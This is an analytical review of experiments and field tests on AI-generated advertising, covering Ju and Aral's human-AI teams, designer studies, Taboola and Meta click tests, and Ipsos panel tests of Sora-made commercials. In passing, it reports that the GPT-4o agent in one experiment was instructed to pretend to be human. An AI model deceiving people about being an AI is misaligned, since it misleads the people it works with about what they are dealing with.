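Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran one of the largest of these experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their first version reported that workers with an AI partner made 60 per cent more ads each, and their revision of October 2026 lowers this to 50 per cent. The revision leaves out 83 human pairs in which one partner dropped out. Because both partners had to confirm each ad, those pairs may have submitted few, and including them probably made human teams look worse than they were.

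### How the experiment worked

In October 2024, Ju and Aral recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay, and randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent. In the final sample of 2,234 people, 1,258 had an AI partner and 976 had a human one. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each received $9 and a chance of a $100 prize, which depended on both the number and the quality of the ads.

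The partners worked on Pairit, a platform that combines a shared document with a chat window. Each ad had a headline, a main text, a description and a picture, which could be either one of seven stock images or a new one generated with DALL-E 3. The AI agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could do everything a human partner could, except submit the finished ad. It was instructed to pretend to be human, but 94.5 per cent of its partners recognised it as AI.

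The teams made 11,024 ads. Ju and Aral recruited another 1,168 people to rate the text, the picture and their own likelihood of clicking on a scale from 1 to 7. In early 2025 they ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the ads received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks.

### What changed with an AI partner

A result is statistically significant here if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

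| Outcome | AI partner compared with human partner | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per worker | 5.8 against 3.9 | Yes |
| Ads per team | 5.8 against 7.6 | Yes |
| Rating of the text | 0.32 points higher | Yes |
| Rating of the picture | 0.14 points lower | Yes |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking | 0.01 points lower | No |
| Variety of the text | Lower | Yes |
| Click-through rate on X | About 1% lower | No |
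| Cost per click on X | 12 cents higher, on an average of $7.53 | No |
| Time readers spent on the report | No difference | No |

The 50 per cent gain is in ads per worker. A person with an AI partner made about a quarter fewer ads than two people together. An employer who replaced one of two workers with the agent would cut output by about a quarter and the wage bill by half, so wages per ad would fall by about a third.

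The experiment can't measure how much the agent contributed, because no participants worked alone. If one person could have made 5.8 ads in 40 minutes without help, the agent added no speed, and the human pairs were slowed down by having to agree with each other. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to other studies in which AI made individuals more productive.

Ju and Aral measured variety with software that turns each ad's words into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far each ad lay from its group's average. Ads made with the agent were more alike by this measure, which covers only the text, not the pictures. Some similarity was likely because every agent ran on the same model. Ju and Aral had randomly given the agents different personalities, but these probably varied less than real people's do. Advertising agencies that all use the same chatbot could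 also end up with similar ads.

### Whether the text and image effects cancelled out

Ju and Aral argue that ads made with the AI agent did about as well on X as those by human pairs because the agent improved the text but worsened the pictures. The raters' answers fit this explanation, since they liked the text more and the pictures less, and said they were equally likely to click on either kind of ad.

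Changes in text and picture quality explain the clicks on X less well. Each extra point in the text rating was associated with a click-through rate about 3.5 per cent higher. The agent raised the text rating by about a third of a point, so better text should have brought roughly 1 per cent more clicks. At the average click-through rate of 0.14 per cent, that is about 15 extra clicks per million impressions. Worse pictures should have reduced clicks by only about 0.1 per cent, because picture ratings barely predicted clicks. A further drop of about 2 per cent, which neither rating explains, cancelled the gain from the text. This drop was not statistically significant and may be chance.

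The explanation requires the two effects to work in opposite directions, and they did so only for cost per click. Worse pictures added about 2 cents and better text saved about 2.6 cents, but neither effect was significant. In the 2025 version, Ju and Aral had reported that ads with better pictures performed significantly better on X. In the revision, the link between picture ratings and cost per click is weak and not significant.

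The finding of no overall difference is also imprecise. The ads averaged about four clicks each, so the true effect of an AI partner on the click-through rate could plausibly lie between a 6 per cent loss and a 4 per cent gain. The experiment rules out a large effect in either direction, but a 4 per cent gain would matter to an advertiser with a big budget.

### What people did differently

Participants with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than those in human pairs, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task. A typical message asked the agent for a picture of a professional at a desk, whereas one participant in a human pair apologised for going to get coffee. Participants with an AI partner also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. The agent wrote 58 per cent of the text, compared with an average of 50 per cent for a partner in a human pair.

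Ju and Aral propose that people who don't have to maintain a relationship with their partner can give instructions, hand over the writing and get more done. Random assignment supports the first part of this, because the AI partner changed how people communicated and how much they edited. It doesn't show that these changes caused the extra ads or the better text. The evidence for that comes from comparing people within the AI group, who chose how to work. For example, a person with good judgement may both give clear instructions and recognise a good headline.

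The comparisons within the AI group support the explanation for quality better than for speed:

- People who delegated more had better-rated text, but they made fewer ads and their text was more alike.
- People who sent more task-focused messages had higher ratings for both text and pictures. But the estimates imply that someone who wrote only about the task would have made just half an ad more than someone who never did.

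If delegation were the main reason for the higher output, the people who delegated most should have made the most ads. Randomly assigning some people to delegate more would be a better test.

The link between text ratings and clicks is also a correlation, because text quality was not assigned at random. The estimated 1 per cent gain in clicks therefore combines a randomised result, that the agent improved the text, with this correlation.

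### How far the results carry

The participants were online workers, not advertising staff, and they had no brand rules or client to satisfy. They all advertised the same document for one think tank. Shampoo ads depend more on pictures, so an AI partner that is weak at pictures might hurt them more.

Both groups had DALL-E 3 and generated about the same number of images per person. The lower picture ratings therefore don't show that generated images are worse than photographs. Ju and Aral suspect that the ratings were lower because GPT-4o was poor at judging which pictures look appealing, and because people with an AI partner had no colleague to argue with.

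OpenAI has retired DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Newer generators differ considerably. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) rates ad images at three stages of production, and four recent models scored between 3.2 and 4.0 out of 5 on one question at the mock-up stage. A better generator would help human pairs too, so it wouldn't necessarily close the gap in picture ratings. An AI partner that is better at judging images might, and far more capable models have replaced GPT-4o since 2024. The experiment probably understates what an AI partner can do now, but it's hard to guess by how much.

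### Professional designers

Advertisers more often give a trained designer a generator than replace a colleague with an agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues tested the first arrangement in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, in which 120 working designers each made an ad for a farm product from a poor rural area. The job had two stages, finding an idea and executing it. One group used the image generator Midjourney V6.1 only for the first stage, another only for the second, a third for both and a fourth for neither. Three design professionals rated the work on a seven-point scale after each stage.

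Designers who used Midjourney to find ideas scored about 2.7 points higher for novelty at that stage and took 12 minutes longer. Part of the difference in scores may come from generated pictures looking more finished than sketches. By the end of the job, the difference had shrunk to about 1.6 points, which is still large. Designers who used Midjourney only for execution took almost 15 minutes longer than those without it, and their work did not improve significantly.

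An earlier experiment compared trained design students with beginners from other subjects. The 192 students designed a poster with an old version of Stable Diffusion, which helped both groups about equally with ideas. In the execution stage, the beginners improved clearly, while the design students did not improve significantly and took 57 per cent longer.

Hou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to "expertise fixation", experts' tendency to stick to methods that have worked for them before, citing the higher number of revisions by professionals with the generator (16.3 on average against 13.0). But professionals may also have revised more because they saw faults that beginners missed, in which case the extra time was good quality control. The slowdown was smaller, and not statistically significant, among professionals who had Midjourney from the start, so some of it may come from fitting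 a generator into a design already under way.

In another experiment, reported in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. Access to an image generator cut the time by 24 minutes on average, and quality did not change significantly. Artists who used it reached a score of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes, compared with an hour without it. After that their pictures improved slowly, and many stopped early. About a third finished with a worse picture than they had made unaided.

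These artists could choose whether and when to use the generator, and a fifth of those with access never did. That freedom may explain why they saved time while the designers didn't. Their pictures also stayed as varied as before, unlike the text in Ju and Aral's experiment. An artist who directs a generator and then paints over the result has more chances to make it distinctive than someone who accepts a paragraph from an agent.

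### Who gains most and who does best

Beginners usually gain more than experts, but the evidence is stronger in some trials than in others. The weakest illustrators improved most, although the differences between skill groups weren't significant. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) found that Figma's AI tool saved product managers about 35 per cent of their time on interface design and professional designers about 17 per cent, which was only just significant. The researchers work for Figma, and the tasks involved editing an app, not making ads.

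Copywriting shows a similar pattern, but the results also depend on how people use the AI. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan, who had experts and non-experts write ads. Non-experts who asked a chatbot for feedback on their drafts caught up with the experts. Experts who let it write the first draft did worse than experts who worked without it.

The people who gain most from using AI do not necessarily do the best work with it. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists and laypeople using the same image generator. The artists copied pictures more accurately and came up with more varied ideas.

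The German study by Zuber, Graf and Bergelt-Stephan (2026), *Mensch. Maschine. Kreativität*, came closer to agency work. Ten teams answered the same real advertising brief, and a jury of experienced advertising people judged the results. Creative professionals with AI did best, narrowly ahead of professionals without it. Laypeople with AI did poorly, as did AI alone. With only ten teams, the narrow lead could easily be luck, but the gap between professionals and laypeople was much wider. The jury couldn't reliably tell which entries involved AI, so it probably wasn't marking the laypeople down for using it.

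## Live tests of whether generated ads get more clicks

Other researchers have run live tests on news sites, Instagram, Google's ad network and email, using companies' own ads or larger samples than Ju and Aral's. Their main results range from no difference to a gain of about 50 per cent for the generated ads, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each team compared.

### Sibling ads on Taboola

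The Taboola records that Exner and colleagues used to measure adoption also show how people responded to the ads. Comparing ads with generated images to all other ads would be misleading, because advertisers chose whether to use the Ad Maker and for which campaigns. Advertisers often test several versions of an ad, so the researchers looked for what they call sibling ads, which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign and landing page. In one pair, the headline "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" ran with two different pictures.

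The researchers kept only sets with at least one generated and one human-made image. When the first ad in a set stopped running, they stopped counting the others too, because advertisers run successful ads longer. This left 4,633 ads in 1,186 sets from 202 advertisers. About a quarter of the ads had generated images.

Across all these sets, generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76 per cent (885,434 clicks from 117 million impressions), and human-made images had 0.65 per cent (1,639,340 clicks from 253 million). The rate for generated images was 17 per cent higher, but the difference disappears when each ad is compared only with the other ads in its set. A made-up example with two campaigns shows how this can happen.

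| Campaign | Generated images | Human-made images | Click-through rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebos | 6,000 clicks from 600,000 impressions | 4,000 from 400,000 | 1.0% |
| Bank accounts | 2,000 from 400,000 | 3,000 from 600,000 | 0.5% |
| Both together | 8,000 from 1,000,000 | 7,000 from 1,000,000 | 0.8% against 0.7% |

In each campaign the two kinds of image do equally well. The generated images lead overall only because more of their impressions came from the gazebo campaign, which has a higher click-through rate with either kind of image. Click-through rates in real campaigns differ by more than this. In four example pairs of ads that Exner and colleagues presented in 2026, the rates ranged from 0.46 to 1.98 per cent, while the two ads in each pair differed by 8 to 20 per cent.

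To remove such differences, the researchers gave every set and every calendar day its own baseline:

log-odds of a click = b × generated image + c × generated caption + set baseline + day baseline

Generated images got an estimated 7 per cent fewer clicks (b = −0.073), but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more, so the difference is not significant. When the researchers also held constant the price of the ad space, the wording and image features such as colour and contrast, the estimate was 4 per cent fewer. The first estimate is more useful to advertisers because a generator changes colour and contrast, and holding them constant removes part of the generator's effect.

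That range is wide despite the 2.5 million clicks because Exner and colleagues calculated the standard error of b from the variation between sets. They report 0.069, roughly fifty times the 0.0013 or so it would be if every impression were an independent trial. A researcher can learn a lot about one picture from a hundred thousand impressions of it, but very little about generated pictures in general. The smaller tests below have the same problem, and few of them include enough different ads to solve it.

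Taboola's delivery software may also have affected the results. Generated images received about 27 per cent fewer impressions a day than their siblings, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers treat the two groups as equal in impressions. They also argue, reasonably, that advertisers care about the combined effect of the picture and the software, but this means the test can't isolate the effect of the picture.

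Small and inexperienced advertisers gained relatively more from generated images. Arbitrage advertisers, which buy cheap clicks to send people to pages full of more profitable ads, got significantly fewer clicks with them. These companies depend on click-through rates and had probably optimised their images already.

### Pictures that look generated

Exner and colleagues then asked paid online workers to judge the 1,751 different images in the sets. Five people rated each image on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". They mistook a quarter of the human-made images for AI-generated ones and failed to recognise 59 per cent of the generated ones.

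Their ratings nevertheless correlated with clicks. Generated images that did not look generated had an average click-through rate of 0.79 per cent, compared with 0.62 per cent for those that did. Human-made images averaged 0.67 per cent if they looked human-made and 0.55 per cent if they looked like AI. These are raw averages, so they could mislead in the same way as the 0.76 per cent. The researchers therefore added the ratings to their regression. The last column below converts its coefficients into differences in clicks.

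| How the image looked to raters | Share of generated images | Clicks compared with a human-made image that got the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 6% | 33% more |
| Likely human-made | 41% | 17% more |
| Not sure | 12% | 3% more |
| Likely AI-generated | 33% | 10% fewer |
| Definitely AI-generated | 8% | 21% fewer |

The average difference is so small because the gains in the upper rows and the losses in the lower rows roughly cancel out. Only the generated ads that pass for human work do better than their human-made siblings, although *Sibling Rivalry*, a Marketing Science Institute summary for marketers, says that generated ads "outperform" them.

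The raters' judgements can't establish that people dislike AI and click less when they notice it, because how artificial an image looked was not assigned at random. A picture with garbled lettering looks generated and is also a bad picture, so people might ignore it without thinking about AI. Viewers scrolling past a news story also look less closely than someone paid to spot fakes, so they may not notice that an image is generated. An advertiser can still use the result without knowing the cause, by showing a handful of people each candidate image and dropping those that look artificial.

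These regression figures come from the paper's January 2025 version. Exner and colleagues revised it in December 2025 with a new title and a fifth author, Ziqian Ding. The revision uses the same 4,633 ads and has the same main findings, but the result for aesthetics has reversed. In the first version, people tended to take images with high aesthetic scores for human work. In the abstract that Exner and colleagues published in February 2026, high aesthetics "tend to signal AI use". The revised analysis includes six more measures of composition, such as visual complexity, which may explain the reversal because each estimate in a regression depends on the other variables included. Large faces made an image look human-made in both versions. A designer should probably not rely on rules about such features until someone confirms them with other data.

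The Ad Maker ran on Stable Diffusion 2 (2022). When the researchers regenerated 48 of the images with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 (2024), raters found the new ones somewhat less artificial, though still close to "not sure" on average. The revised paper tested models from 2024 and 2025, and MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports that people still recognised some of those models' pictures. If looking artificial causes the loss of clicks, images from today's generators should get more clicks than human-made ones on average, but nobody has repeated the sibling comparison with them.

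### Altered ads and new ads

On Taboola, advertisers generated the pictures, and Exner and colleagues compared them with other pictures. Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, of New York University and Emory University, asked how much of an ad a generator should make. They compared ads by human experts, the same ads after a generator altered them, and ads a generator made from scratch. The alterations included new backgrounds and faces, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

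The team ran ads for beauty products on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and apps. According to Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post from a company that sells ad-generating software, the ads received 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks across ten versions. The fully generated ads had a click-through rate of 4.44 per cent, 19 per cent higher than the human ads' 3.73 per cent. The altered ads did not do significantly better than the human ones. The abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives the gain as "up to 19%", so some of the estimates were presumably lower.

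Suppose that Google showed the ten versions equally often. Each then had about 10,600 impressions, which gives about 395 clicks for the human version and 471 for a generated one. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is roughly

√(1/395 + 1/471) ≈ 0.068

so the true gain could plausibly lie between 4 and 36 per cent. This range covers only luck in who happened to click. It leaves out the differences between one design and another, and a gap of 19 per cent could easily separate two ads by the same designer. The Decoder's examples from the study show one human-made shampoo ad beside five altered and four generated ones. If the live test had a single human design as well, it says more about that design than about human designers.

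The team also ran a laboratory experiment to find out why the altered ads did worse. Participants found them new but less believable, which made them less willing to buy. The generated ads stirred more emotion and were easier to take in at a glance. The researchers attribute the altered ads' weaker results to the fixed layout and product, which they say prevent the generator from making a coherent picture. An earlier conference paper by Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same ranking in laboratory experiments and existing data, before the team had run a live test.

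Clicks rose most, by about 15 per cent, when the generator also designed the packaging. A shampoo company would have to manufacture the generated bottle before using this result, because otherwise customers who clicked on the ad would be sent a different one. Unilever and Wyndham start from the real product, an approach closer to the team's altered ads, so they may be getting cheaper ads without more clicks per impression.

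### What a label costs

The same team added notices such as "AI-generated" to some of the ads. Ads with a notice had an estimated click-through rate of 2.56 per cent, 31.5 per cent below the 3.73 per cent for human-made ads without one. Again assuming equal shares, the plausible range for the loss is 20 to 41 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect of the label itself is less certain. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* attributes the whole 31.5 per cent drop in clicks to telling people about the AI, but according to The Decoder, the comparison is with human-made ads that had no label. If labelled, fully generated ads had a click-through rate of 2.56 per cent, the right comparison is with the 4.44 per cent for such ads without a label, and the label reduced clicks by 42 per cent. If the team's statistical model instead applied the label's effect to the human baseline,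 31.5 per cent is the right figure. Either reduction would outweigh the 19 per cent gain from generating the ad.

A label does not always have such an effect. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a label. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and many people couldn't recall afterwards where the picture had come from. Choosing a newsletter is different from clicking on an ad, but the contrast suggests that a label's effect depends largely on whether people notice it and think it matters to their decision. A notice inside a small banner is hard to miss, while one behind a platform's menu may have almost no effect.

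People may also get used to labels. The researchers tested them when few ads had one, so a labelled ad stood out more than it would if most ads had labels. For now, an advertiser who expects to lose a fifth or more of its clicks has a strong reason not to disclose AI use unless a law or a platform requires it. This fits Resemble AI's finding that almost none of the ads it flagged mentioned AI.

### Choosing the best of many

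A generator can make fifty pictures for a few dollars, so advertisers can make many and use only the best. Three teams tested ads whose images people had picked this way, and all three found larger gains than the Taboola study did.

For *The power of generative marketing* (2025), Hartmann, Exner and Domdey worked with a company that sells courses in online marketing. The company's chief executive chose a stock photograph of two hands holding puzzle pieces at sunset. A program turned the photograph into a written description, which the researchers gave to seven image generators as the prompt. They then tested the generated images against the photograph as ads on Meta's platform for a few days in early 2024, spending about $50 on each ad.

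| Picture | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, the best generator | 16,579 | 133 | 0.80% |
| SDXL Turbo, the worst generator | 20,015 | 81 | 0.40% |
| All seven generators together | 134,885 | 708 | 0.52% |
| Stock photograph, both campaigns | 38,137 | 199 | 0.52% |

The headline result was that DALL-E 3's picture did 52 per cent better than the stock photograph in the same campaign. The seven generated pictures together did exactly as well as the photograph, which agrees with the Taboola study. Chance would produce a gap as large as DALL-E 3's about once in 500 comparisons, but the researchers tested seven generators, so the chance of at least one such gap is nearer one in 70. DALL-E 3's picture probably was better, but the 52 per cent is likely to be too high, because the researchers used the same few days of clicks to pick the winner and to measure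 its lead.

The click-through rate also overstates what advertisers would have gained from DALL-E 3's picture, because Meta charged about 12 per cent more for each impression of it than of the photograph. For the same $50, the generated picture brought 133 clicks and the photograph 98, a gain of 36 per cent.

The researchers think the picture did well because it showed the puzzle from the viewer's own position, while the photograph showed another person's hands. A photographer could have taken a picture from that position too. If the researchers are right, the generator helped by supplying a different composition for four cents, while the other six generators supplied compositions that were no better or were worse.

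Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, built a system that both generates and selects ad images. It made landscape backgrounds for the Instagram ads of an outdoor-activities company. Its generator is of a type that predates the noise-removing models. One network makes layouts of sky, trees and water, and another tries to tell them from real ones. The system described each background's layout and style with 304 numbers, which two further networks used to predict how many people would click and whether the company's managers would accept the picture as suitable for the brand. In each of nine rounds of live trials, the system tested the backgrounds whose results would most improve its predictions, then updated those predictions. The pictures predicted to get the most clicks were mostly not the ones that managers were predicted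 to be most likely to accept.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that in the final test, the system's ads had a mean click-through rate of 0.98 per cent, 51 per cent higher than the 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's ads. The system's ads also varied less. A second AI, which picked backgrounds only for their looks, reached 0.78 per cent. This suggests that about two fifths of the system's lead over the designer did not depend on the click data.

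The test used only one designer, and another might have done better or worse. The system also had nine rounds of results to learn from, and a designer who had seen the clicks on nine earlier batches might have improved too. The test therefore compares a long process of trial and selection with one person's batch of work. An advertiser might face that choice in practice, but the result is weak evidence that the generator makes better pictures.

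The team ran the system's ads again 18 months later, without retraining it, against the company's current campaign. It was the booking season, and both did far better than before, with click-through rates of 3.38 per cent for the system and 3.24 per cent for the company. The system's lead had shrunk to 4 per cent. INFORMS presents this as confirming that what the system had learned was durable. But reliably detecting a gap that small would take around 260,000 impressions on each side, and INFORMS gives no impression counts. The smaller lead could mean that the company's new designs were better than the first designer's, that tastes had changed, or that the first test overstated the system's advantage. The second test does support the claim that generated backgrounds made a year and a half earlier were no worse than new human work.

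The largest test of selection concerned words. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, most of them at Meta, tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million people. People had written ten of them, and the other 40 came from a procedure in four steps:

1. A language model reads one of the human texts and writes five alternatives.
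2. A small second model, trained on the advertiser's past tests, ranks the five.
3. The language model reads the ranking, works out what the better ones have in common and writes five more.
4. The second model ranks all ten, and the best goes forward.

The researchers repeated the process many times, and staff reviewed the winners before launch. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1 per cent higher than the best human one, and the six best versions were all AI-made. The AI lead was 46.7 per cent for a push notification and 36.2 per cent for a second email.

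The AI did less well in the full ranking. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human text, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the 40 AI versions did. The AI also had four times as many entries, so if the AI and human texts had been equally good, an AI text would still have come first 80 per cent of the time, and AI texts would have taken the first six places 24 per cent of the time.

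Testing 40 AI texts against ten human ones does not by itself explain a lead of 45 per cent. If both kinds had the same average and the same spread, the best of 40 would usually beat the best of ten by much less. The most likely explanation is that the AI texts varied more. For example, if both kinds had the same average open rate, but the standard deviation was 15 per cent of that average for the human texts and 35 per cent for the AI texts, the best of 40 AI texts would beat the best of ten human texts by about 43 per cent. Half of the AI texts would still be below average, so an advertiser would gain only if it could find the good ones.

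### What it costs to find a winner

The text that Meta's second model ranked first finished 43rd of 50 in the live test, below the average human text. The model ranked the eventual winner 19th. None of its top ten beat the best human text, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. The model could help to produce a good shortlist, but a live test was still needed to pick the best text.

A live test needs a lot of people. To detect a difference d between two ads whose click-through rate is about p, a common rule of thumb requires

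impressions per ad ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If the click-through rate is 0.7 per cent, detecting a one-tenth difference (0.07 points) takes about 230,000 impressions for each ad. Hartmann and colleagues paid about $2.60 per thousand impressions, so testing one ad would cost around $600 and testing fifty would cost $30,000, compared with $2 to make the fifty pictures with DALL-E 3.

Software that shifts impressions during the test, like Wyndham's, can reduce the waste. When Lee, Samson and colleagues simulated a test of 40 emails on 100,000 people, such software cut the opens lost to weak versions by about two thirds compared with an even split, but made little difference to which version won. They also warn that their method needs an archive of past tests and fast feedback, which smaller advertisers may not have.

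Advertisers with millions of impressions are therefore best placed to profit from making many versions of an ad. A small shop gets most of its benefit from having a decent picture at all, which may be why small advertisers gained more on Taboola. Making different versions for different people, as Wyndham does, may not help either. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* describes a live test on Meta's platforms in which three language models wrote text ads tailored to four groups of people. The tailored ads did not significantly raise engagement.

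### Clicks and purchases

All of these tests except the email ones use clicks as their main result. The email tests mostly use opens, which come before clicks. Clicks are easy to count and arrive within hours, but they are a poor measure of what most advertisers want. On Taboola, more than 99 in 100 impressions produced no click, and click-through rate does not measure any effect the ads had on those viewers.

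More clicks may not lead to more sales. If generated ads bring 19 per cent more clicks but the share of clickers who buy falls by 16 per cent, the advertiser sells about the same amount and, if it pays by the click, pays more for the ads. A striking picture of an imaginary shampoo bottle could well have this effect, by attracting people who lose interest when they see the real one.

Among ads meant to sell something, Exner and colleagues found that the share of clickers who went on to buy was about 18 per cent higher for generated images, with a plausible range from 5 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. They conclude that generated images raise clicks "without sacrificing conversions". The data rule out a large drop in conversions, but a small drop or a large gain is still possible. The gain in clicks applies only to images that don't look generated.

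*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a field experiment in which an online retail platform used AI to rewrite the titles of its sellers' products in Google Shopping ads. Sales, the share of people who bought and the value of their baskets all fell slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The AI changed only the titles, so the result may not apply to pictures.

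Purchases are so rare that comparing ads conclusively by purchases is expensive. If one in 50 people who click makes a purchase, a test that needs 230,000 impressions per ad to compare clicks needs more than 11 million to compare purchases with the same precision. Few academics can afford that. Meta and Google could run such a test easily because many advertisers already report their sales to them, but neither has published one for generated pictures.

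Many advertisers also don't expect anyone to click. Coca-Cola's Christmas films are meant to make people feel good about the brand the next time they're in a supermarket, perhaps weeks later. Advertisers mostly rely on panel tests to judge such films before or soon after they run.

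## Audience tests of generated commercials

Three research firms that run panel tests, Ipsos, System1 and Kantar, have published results for generated commercials.

### How viewers' answers become a sales forecast

Ipsos shows an ad to recruited viewers in a deliberately distracting setting, because people rarely give ads their full attention at home. It then calculates two scores. Brand attention combines how well viewers remember the ad with whether they connect it to the right brand. Behaviour change is the ad's effect on their inclination to choose that brand. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* multiplies the two to forecast short-term sales. Since 100 is the score of an average ad, the calculation is

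Creative Effect Index = brand attention × behaviour change ÷ 100

Livadic reports in *Misfits and the Machine* that Heinz's "AI Ketchup" ad scored 120 for attention and 150 for behaviour change, for a combined score of 180. To measure long-term effects, Ipsos uses an Equity Effect Index, which replaces behaviour change with the change in how viewers feel about the brand. Because Ipsos multiplies the scores, an ad that viewers enjoy can still score poorly if they credit it to the wrong company.

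Ipsos validates these forecasts itself. It has compared its scores more than 1,000 times with marketing-mix models, which estimate how much each ad, price cut or promotion added to a brand's sales. On an index of sales lift, low-scoring ads averaged 77, middling ads 101 and high-scoring ads 121. Ipsos describes the top group's lift as 44 per cent higher than the bottom group's, but 44 is the gap in points, and the percentage difference is 57. The test can evidently tell strong ads from weak ones, but it is less clear whether it can separate an ad that scores 95 from one that scores 111, because the published check has only three broad groups. Ipsos checks its long-term index against changes in market share from its own brand-tracking surveys.

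System1 rates ads mainly by viewers' emotions. Its Star Rating, which runs from 1 to 5.9, predicts long-term growth, and its Spike Rating predicts short-term sales. About 1 per cent of ads typically reach five stars, according to Ads of Brands' *System1 Finds 2024 is Most Consistent Christmas of Advertising Yet* (2024). Zawya reported that Kantar describes its test, LINK+, as "independently validated".

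Most of the ads used in these checks presumably predate video generators. The forecasts therefore rely on the assumption that a generated ad sells as much as a filmed ad with the same score. That is reasonable if viewers can't tell the difference, but less so if they later learn that the ad was generated and dislike that.

### Ten aired commercials and ten generated ones

In May 2026, Ipsos and two professors at Syracuse University published a test of whether AI could replace the whole creative team. They proceeded in four steps:

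1. They chose ten 30-second commercials for food and household products (Cheerios, Febreze and Herbal Essences), clothes (H&M and Old Navy), cars (Fiat), smart glasses (Ray-Ban Meta), pet supplies (Chewy), tax software (TurboTax) and payment cards (Visa).
2. Adam Peruta, one of the professors, had Google's Gemini work backwards from each commercial to a brief that could have produced it, covering the objective, audience, message and tone.
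3. Gemini turned each brief into a new concept and a shot list.
4. OpenAI's Sora 2 made a film from the shot list, and nobody edited the result.

Ipsos tested the 20 ads on 3,000 Americans, or 150 per ad if each person saw one. It reports that the human-made ads were 14 per cent stronger on the short-term index and 17 per cent stronger on the long-term one. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) puts the human-made ads 11 points above Ipsos' benchmark for predicted short-term sales and the generated ads five points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the scores are 111 and 95, so the human-made ads scored 17 per cent higher than the generated ads, and the generated ads scored 14 per cent lower than the human-made ones. Ipsos' short-term figure of 14 per cent may therefore be the amount by which the generated ads trailed.

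Viewers' opinions of the ads differed less than the forecasts did.

| Viewers who thought the ad was | Human-made ads | Generated ads |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching | 56% | 52% |
| Entertaining | 55% | 48% |
| Unique | 52% | 47% |
| Imaginative | 49% | 46% |
| Something people will talk about | 40% | 37% |

Ipsos reports that only 25 per cent of people who saw a generated ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University puts the share at 13 per cent, the same as for people who saw a human-made ad. Equal shares would mean that viewers couldn't tell the two kinds of ad apart, while 25 per cent for generated ads and 13 per cent for human-made ones would mean that some viewers could.

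Ipsos also asked people whether ads made with or without AI were more emotionally engaging. Forty-six per cent chose ads made without it, and 18 per cent chose ads made with it. But Ipsos never definitively told viewers which kind they had watched, so these answers mostly reflect what people think of AI ads in general.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The human-made ads scored 111, which is 11 points above the typical ad in Ipsos' records, and the generated ads scored five points below the typical ad. An advertiser whose commercials are usually ordinary would therefore lose less by switching than the gap between the two groups suggests. The researchers don't explain how they picked the ten originals, but commercials that people remember or can easily find years later are likely to be good.

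The researchers chose ads from before 2021 to be sure they were made without AI. At least one, for Ray-Ban smart glasses, seems to be newer, because Ray-Ban and Facebook (now Meta) launched their first smart glasses in September 2021. Age could help or hurt the human-made ads, since some viewers may have seen them before and others may have found the clothes and cars dated.

Peruta says the human and AI ads "started from the same brief", but the human teams never saw Gemini's brief, which describes a finished ad. The generated ads used a strategy that professionals had already worked out, which probably helped them. But they were also at a disadvantage, because after the shot list people only rejected versions with disfigured bodies, strange movements or awkward eating. Commercial teams that use generators, such as Coca-Cola's, edit and repair the footage and add music. The test measures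 nearly full automation with a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

The number of ads is also small. Suppose ads' scores typically lie 25 points from the average. The difference between two groups of ten would then have a standard error of

25 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 11 points

and chance alone would produce a gap of 16 points or more about one time in six. It would do so less often if a popular brand raises the scores of both its ads. Adding viewers would not solve this problem, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten ads of each kind.

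The results for individual ads suggest, with even less certainty, where a generator might do well. The generated ads for Febreze and Herbal Essences, which presented a problem, a product that solves it and a reason to believe the claim, did well. Both Cheerios ads ranked near the top of Ipsos' database, and Ipsos credits the brief, which was about keeping your heart healthy for the people who need you. The human-made Chewy holiday ad, an emotional story, was the most effective of all 20 ads, while its generated counterpart was average.

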